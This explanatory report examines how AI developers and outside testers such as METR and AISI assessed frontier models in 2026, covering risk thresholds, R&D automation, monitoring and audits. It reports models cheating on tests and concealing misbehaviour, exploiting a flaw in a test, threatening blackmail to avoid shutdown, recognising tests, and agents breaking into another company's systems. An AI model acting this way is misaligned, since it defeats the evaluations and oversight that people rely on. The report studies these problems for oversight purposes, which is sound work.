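OpenAI had to interpret nearly every phrase in its definition of "Critical" to conclude that these results met it. The definition requires "many" systems, and the card describes full trials on two hardened products. The definition also requires exploits made "without human intervention", but in the browser trial people noticed that the first success was incomplete and set the next task. In OpenAI's plain-language explanation, the threshold requires that no person guide each step, which is easier to satisfy.

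The security company Irregular, an outside tester, found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A strict reader could argue from this finding, which OpenAI published in the same card, that Astra falls short of Critical.

Given the doubt, OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which is reasonable because it warns that test results are a lower limit on what a model can do. The rating also worked against the company in one way, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented working attacks on a current browser and operating system, because the makers of both products would know. A high rating does have some advertising value, though, particularly for a company that wants to sell its models to security teams.

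Readers cannot fully check OpenAI's claims. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because some users may not have installed fixes yet. The benchmark of recent flaws and Sandbox Bench are internal. Even the public benchmark results are hard to reproduce, because OpenAI's September scores are for Astra with special access for defensive security work. A customer who ran the same test on the ordinary version would probably get a lower score, and couldn't tell whether the gap came from OpenAI's safeguards or an exaggerated claim.

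The public evidence for the decision to release Astra is weaker than the public evidence for the rating. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. The system card summarizes the internal report that informed this decision but omits details that might help attackers. OpenAI had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and a failure of the safeguards would harm many people who never see the full report.

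### One weapons threshold reached, the next not

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, contains the opposite kind of claim, that a model cannot do something. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as for two earlier models.

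The argument about CB-2 relies on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, another recent Anthropic model:

1. Anthropic had found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that, in its view, disqualified that model from CB-2.
2. Across the company's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.
3. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the disqualifying weaknesses.
4. Because of these weaknesses, the model is limited in how far it can replace scarce human experts, so it does not reach CB-2.

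The second and third steps rest on measured test scores, but calling the differences modest and the weaknesses disqualifying is Anthropic's judgment. The word "several" leaves open that the model did improve on other weaknesses. The conclusion also assumes that determined users could not work around the remaining weaknesses, for instance by giving the model better tools or having a specialist correct its errors.

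This reasoning is efficient when companies release models every few weeks, but it makes each assessment depend on the one before. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, the same mistake would carry over to Opus 5.5. Several modest improvements could also add up to a large one. Checking whether the old weaknesses persist guards against this, as long as the company keeps looking for evidence that would change its mind.

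MCNAIR, a group that assessed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the verdict depended heavily on evaluations run by people. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that it knew of, an RNA sequence design task, was in the Opus 4.8 system card from May. Human evaluations may well be better, because experts can notice subtle errors that an automated grader would miss, but they are slow and hard for anyone else to repeat. An outsider would need the same specialists, the same tasks and a version of the model without its biological safeguards.

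Readers also have to track changes to the threshold itself. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi objected that Anthropic had redefined CB-2 earlier in 2026. A model previously met the threshold if it could significantly help people who want to build such a weapon, but now it must be able to functionally substitute for scarce, world-class experts. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach and the change therefore a weakening of the policy. He also pointed out that Anthropic described the change as a revision in the policy but as a clarification in the system card.

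A narrower definition may be an improvement if a shortage of top experts prevents attacks, though Thezvi doubts that this shortage is the only obstacle that matters. The verdict "not CB-2" means less than it would have under the old wording, because a model could give an attacker substantial help and still pass. Anthropic could make such changes easier to assess by also stating, for at least one release, how the model would have been classified under the old definition.

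OpenAI asked a similar question about Astra and answered it differently. Its Critical level for biology concerns whether a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI ran four tests that stand in for this ability and set a provisional threshold for each. In one, the model predicts which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528 on this test, below the threshold of 0.600, and also fell short on the other three. Readers can see how far Astra is below the thresholds and track the gap from model to model. The weakness of this approach is the link between the tests and the danger, because none of the tests involves designing a weapon, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had difficulty choosing thresholds for the three newest.

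### A capability that only the developer can see

Outsiders can test a released model's knowledge of biology, but they have no comparable way to find out how much of a company's own research its models do. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks show what AI systems can do but not how much those systems speed up the development of the next ones, and that seeing this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

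In September 2026 Anthropic published results from its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models carry out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

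To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how people and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

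Anthropic supplied the records and the research subject, and its models did the rating. A Claude model might overestimate what another Claude model contributed, or take an employee's brief message as a sign that the employee did little. The sample would also miss work that people do without writing anything down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges both the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A moderate rating error wouldn't erase the increase from under 1% to 26%, but the exact level is much less certain.

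It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would benefit more from a high figure or a low one. A high figure would help it market Claude to companies that want to automate their own work, and would support the case Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has publicly made for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. But a company worried about alarming regulators would prefer a low figure.

The index can be consistent with the Opus 5.5 system card, published five days later, in which Anthropic states that the model is far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. This can be shown with a rough calculation, assuming that 26% of tasks means 26% of working time. If Claude finished its share instantly and the rest took as long as before, all the work would take 74% of the original time, a speedup of only 1.35 times. For the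 pace to double, the remaining work would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. That is quite possible when AI already collaborates on most of it, so the index would be a useful early warning even before the threshold is reached.

Anthropic released figures on supervision at the same time. In August, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any moment on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect. It blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These figures show that people look at little of the work directly, but they don't measure how safe the work is, because a monitor that missed most dangerous actions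 would also block few actions.

None of the laws requires a developer to calculate such an index. California's confidential summary on internal use comes closest, but a company on a three-month schedule would have filed only about two summaries while Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26%. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that other developers could produce the same measure and have third parties validate it. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether 26% is typical of the industry.

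### Thresholds, methods and missing details

Both system cards depend on thresholds that the companies set themselves and can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a wider assessment from August, lists new thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. California requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but the changes don't need the state's approval. Some changes are unavoidable. For example, OpenAI retired the tests it had used for the level below Critical in cybersecurity because its models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

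How a company scores a test can matter as much as where it sets the threshold. On one OpenAI test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the expert score of 80% that serves as the threshold. But the model had refused many questions because of its safety training. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold.

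Such choices make comparisons between companies unreliable even when they use the same test. OpenAI tested Astra on 322 questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory, written for the nonprofit SecureBio. Astra scored 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as successes. SecureBio tested a pre-release version itself and got 58% after excluding refused questions. All three figures are legitimate, but someone who compared one of them with a competitor's score calculated differently could easily rank the models wrongly. Anthropic and OpenAI also both use ExploitBench, but OpenAI slightly changed the scoring and software between two of its own system cards.

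Companies also differ in how much they publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasted Google's brief overview with Anthropic's 150 pages after each company released a major model in late 2025. He complained that both sometimes described a test without giving the result. The state laws call for summaries of risk assessments but set no common format, so both styles may be acceptable. A shared list of tests and a rule for handling refusals would help readers more than additional pages.

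Some errors are visible only to people who can read a model's full working. One of OpenAI's biology tests asked models to find which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without telling them how many did. While reviewing the test, OpenAI noticed that a few intermediate versions of Astra had learned that there was only one, because the name of a setting in the test software included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the flaw and retired the test. Nobody could have found the flaw from the published scores, and there is no way to know how many similar flaws remain in other companies' tests.

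Unreleased models are even harder to follow. SB 53 requires the public report when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company never triggers it. In August, OpenAI warned about Astra almost four weeks before releasing it, though California's disclosure rules did not require the warning. Anthropic's August report has a section on its coverage of unreleased models and refers to one system only as "Model 2". These voluntary disclosures are valuable because a developer's most capable model may be one that no customer has used. But a company under more competitive pressure could stop making them without breaking a disclosure rule.

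Finally, the strongest evidence of danger is often the least safe to publish. A complete account of how Astra broke into a browser would convince any security expert, but it would also let criminals do the same. OpenAI likewise keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private and shares them only with selected outside reviewers. In cybersecurity, the need for secrecy usually fades because the software's makers can fix a flaw and then describe it, which lets outsiders check part of what the AI developer claimed. Human biology can't be patched in this way, so evidence about biological weapons may have to stay confidential indefinitely, and the public will have to rely on the people allowed to see it.

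## What outside testers measure

Outside testers can check some of a developer's claims by running their own experiments. In a typical capability test, they give a model a task, tools and a computing budget, run it several times and score the results by rules they set beforehand. Because they control the conditions, they can compare models and see how the results change when they alter one condition, such as the budget. They also test for undesirable behavior, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for.

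A test result strictly applies only to the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results show much beyond those conditions.

### One test from start to finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for measuring how long a task an AI model can complete on its own. On June 26, 2026, it published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor at OpenAI (METR, 2026).

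METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI gave it access to both the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI answered a questionnaire about its main safety claims.

METR then chose its standard collection of tasks, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the time people need as a single scale of difficulty for very different tasks.

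To elicit a model's capabilities, testers connect it to a harness, software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. A model with a poor harness may fail at work it could otherwise do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its own coding harness.

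Testers then run the model repeatedly, because it may solve a task once and fail the next time. From these success rates, METR estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. In simplified form, METR fits this curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, b describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which P is one half.

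Scoring was the hardest part of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR classifies an attempt as cheating when the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or breaking a task's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its ReAct harness, and the estimate depends heavily on how METR counts those attempts.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
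|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The curve explains why the estimates are so far apart. In an invented example where b is 1, a model that completes 60% of tasks that take a person 8 hours has a time horizon of 8 × 60/40, or 12 hours. At 97%, the horizon is 8 × 97/3, or about 259 hours, and one more percentage point would add another 133 hours. When a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, a few disputed attempts can therefore change the estimate by weeks of human work.

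Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a way around a test is also a skill that matters for security. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

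METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested.

Before METR could publish, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

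### Ten attempts at a network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built simulated computer networks for models to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on one of them, The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. In each attempt, the model could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

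Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

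The newer version succeeded twice as often, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A 95% interval shows which true rates are reasonably consistent with the result. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the rate at which a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, which is about 7%. The upper end is the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of them, about 65%. The same calculation gives these intervals for the other models:

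| Model | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 26% to 65%, so both versions could have the same true success rate. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison helps. If the versions were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. At the full budget, those attempts would use 4 billion tokens per version.

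The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real. No model had completed it before. Cooling Tower includes industrial control equipment, but the first version got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial part.

The exact success rate matters less to a defender when an attacker can keep trying, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. At a true rate of 7%, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 50% chance of at least one success. Opus 4.6 failed all ten times, but its true success rate could still be as high as 31%.

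AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access. It can't say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

### What testers learn from different kinds of access

A tester who has only the public interface uses the same product as any customer. This is enough to find out what ordinary users can get a model to do and whether its safeguards stop obvious misuse. The tester needs no special permission and can usually publish freely. But when the model refuses a dangerous request, the tester can't tell whether it would have been able to carry out the request.

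Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. They consider this work valuable but insufficient, because public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a developer's test or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

Testers can measure a model's underlying ability more directly when the developer switches off the safeguards. If they also test the ordinary version on the same tasks, they can compare the results to see how much the safeguards prevent. Testing without safeguards is useful because users sometimes get around them, and anyone who steals a model's weights can remove them. It is also riskier. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testers in which its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests.

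Testers with access to internal records can study things that no test of a finished model would show, including how the developer trained the model and what the model did inside the company. METR did this for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence. METR also wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over it.

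Access to internal material can also change how outside testers judge a developer's argument. Anthropic gave METR such material to help it review a section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticized Anthropic's survey of how employees used the models for its small sample, imprecise questions and framing. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

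From August 12 to October 29, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain too.

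Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a speedup of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included data on unreleased models, which an outsider without internal access could not have obtained. But METR gave little weight to informal internal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The employees had put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company that much faster.

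Readers can't check most of this evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing exactly what caused the speedup could help other companies go faster. This is a plausible safety reason but also a commercial one, and the public can't tell how much each contributed.

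On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning. METR's access let it reach a judgment less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it.

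### Who tests, and with what authority

AISI is a publicly funded part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has its own technical staff and computing power but no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Its U.S. equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also relies on voluntary agreements. These agreements let CAISI test models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

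Private testers have no public authority, and their rights come from contracts with developers. Apollo Research specializes in testing whether models covertly work against their developers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that most evaluators are small nonprofits and that nobody has settled how to pay for their work. METR relies on donations. Testers have a reason to please a developer that pays them, but those that rely on donations may be unable to hire enough people.

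The shortage of time and staff already affects the work. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

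On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order intended to give the federal government earlier access to frontier AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the order directs officials to design a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain "covered frontier models" before release. The access lasts up to 30 days. The order gave several agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and NIST, 60 days for their first tasks, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

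The plan was originally broader. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump postponed the signing from May 21 because he disliked parts of the text, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The final order does not require a license or clearance, and lawmakers who want mandatory review have turned to separate bills.

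The plan also includes classified tests, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to prepare for them. Because the tests are secret, no developer can train a model on the questions, but outside scientists can't check whether the questions are any good. The order also lets developers and the government choose trusted partners to receive early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

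Testers can run many attempts at a simulated attack in thirty days. But "up to 30 days" sets a maximum with no minimum. Testing just before release also comes too late to detect risks from the company's earlier internal use of the model. The government would also need to know which version it was testing. AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed noticeably between two versions with the same name, so a test of an early version could miss abilities in the version customers later receive.

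### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for weeks or months. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

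Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluation adds to an ordinary test by letting evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the staff who make those decisions. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

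The choice of Accenture also raised doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture can supply more staff than a small nonprofit, but it has more to lose if a report upsets a business partner.

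The main dispute was over publication rights. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

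Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started to give METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

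Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights for now. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need its approval to publish. McCandlish said METR's November report on the speed of research came from an earlier, separate project, so it isn't a result of the September promise.

OpenAI announced its own program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. It chose the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

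| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior during the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
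| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

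The program falls short of what Altman had promised, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls it much more restrictive. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work and considers the evaluators well chosen, but objects that they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

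Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

Employees who are unsure what they may tell outside evaluators are also likely to say less. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this.

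### How a test can mislead

The most familiar problem is weak elicitation, such as too small a computing budget. In AISI's simulated networks, the models kept making progress as they used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. AISI therefore plots completed steps against tokens used, which shows whether a larger budget would probably have helped. AISI expects that a larger budget would have helped here, so the newer Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 probably understate its ability.

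Testers sometimes deliberately limit the resources a model can use. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task on a separate collection of shorter cybersecurity tasks, so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers should give it as many resources as an attacker could afford.

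Tests also become too easy. The same collection contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI can tell that these models handle long tasks, but not how long a task must be before they start to fail. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

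AISI is building harder test networks with active defenders and security monitoring, but it has to work quickly. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. At the February rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, so a team that spends a year building a test has to make it far harder than the models available at the start can handle.

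Testers' dependence on the developer can distort results even when everyone is honest. The company usually decides when a tester gets the model and for how long, and a tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want to stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. METR negotiated the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

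Technology can reduce this dependence a little. A developer could keep the prompts that testers send to its computers and train its next model on them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. The evaluator was AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. This arrangement protects the prompts, but the evaluator still needs the company's permission to run the test.

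A striking example from a behavioral test can also be mistaken for a measurement. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional person's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers had deliberately closed off the models' other options. The experiment showed that models could resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

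In a July 2025 report, AISI criticized many such studies for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, which are versions of the test without the feature that supposedly causes the behavior. If a model threatens people just as often when nobody plans to shut it down, self-preservation is a poor explanation for the threats.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be the hardest problem. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than usual or hide an ability. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A test early in training might therefore find little awareness in a model that later develops much more. But these figures come from a single run, and researchers can count only the awareness that appears in a model's output, usually in its chain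 of thought.

How much a model's awareness of being tested distorts a result depends on which test cases it recognizes. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of cases if it suspected nothing, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20.6% of cases at random, testers will see misbehavior in 7.9% of all cases, which is a small error. But the cases that tempt a model to misbehave may also be the ones that look most artificial. If the model recognizes all of those, testers will see no misbehavior, even if it still recognizes only 20.6% of cases overall.

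Testers look in the chain of thought for signs that a model is aware of being tested, and they try to make their scenarios more realistic. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary work. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will combine these approaches by examining whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use and whether such an attempt would be visible in their reasoning. Reading the chain of thought works only if it reflects what the model is doing. If a developer penalizes suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out and behave just as badly.

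METR was somewhat reassured by the bad behavior it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cheating and concealment of misbehavior were fairly overt, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice more serious problems too. It could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to check whether this has happened in a traditional pre-release test, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

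## Checking whether developers keep their promises

Testers find out what a model can do, but checking whether its developer did what it said it would do takes an auditor. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that staff will repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities after any major round of further training, and that a safety committee will approve every release. Running the model can't show whether either promise was kept, so an auditor compares the dates of the training runs with the test logs, reads the committee's minutes and interviews the people who attended its meetings.

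An audit can find that a company followed every rule in its framework while a test finds that its model is dangerous, because the rules are weak. A company that ignores its own rules may also release a harmless model by chance. Audits matter more now that American state laws make a framework's promises legally binding, because someone has to check whether the company keeps them.

### Four levels of assurance

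Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for such audits. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against outside standards. The audit would cover the whole company, since a model can do damage inside it before any customer uses it. It would also cover risks beyond the catastrophes in the state laws, including errors that harm users, theft of their data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

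The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion. It gives rough cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level of assurance | Time and evidence | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to several versions of one model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; undisclosed models; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
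| Moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; favorable test results that the company picked out; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years; full access to all models, records of computing use and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
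| Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A company might promise that a committee approves every release. For limited assurance, an auditor reads the policy and asks a few managers whether they follow it. For moderate assurance, the auditor reads the committee's records for actual releases and reruns some of the safety tests to check the reported scores. For high assurance, the auditor watches the committee make its decisions and checks computing records for models that the committee never saw. Very high assurance allows for the possibility that the company has faked those records. According to the paper, agreements between the United States and China might need this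 level, which isn't feasible yet.

Moderate assurance depends on the sample being representative. Suppose a company makes 200 safety decisions in a year and breaks its own rules in five of them. An auditor who examines 20 decisions at random has only a 41% chance of finding at least one of the violations, and would have to examine 74 to raise that chance to 90%. If the company chooses the 20 decisions, the chance may be zero.

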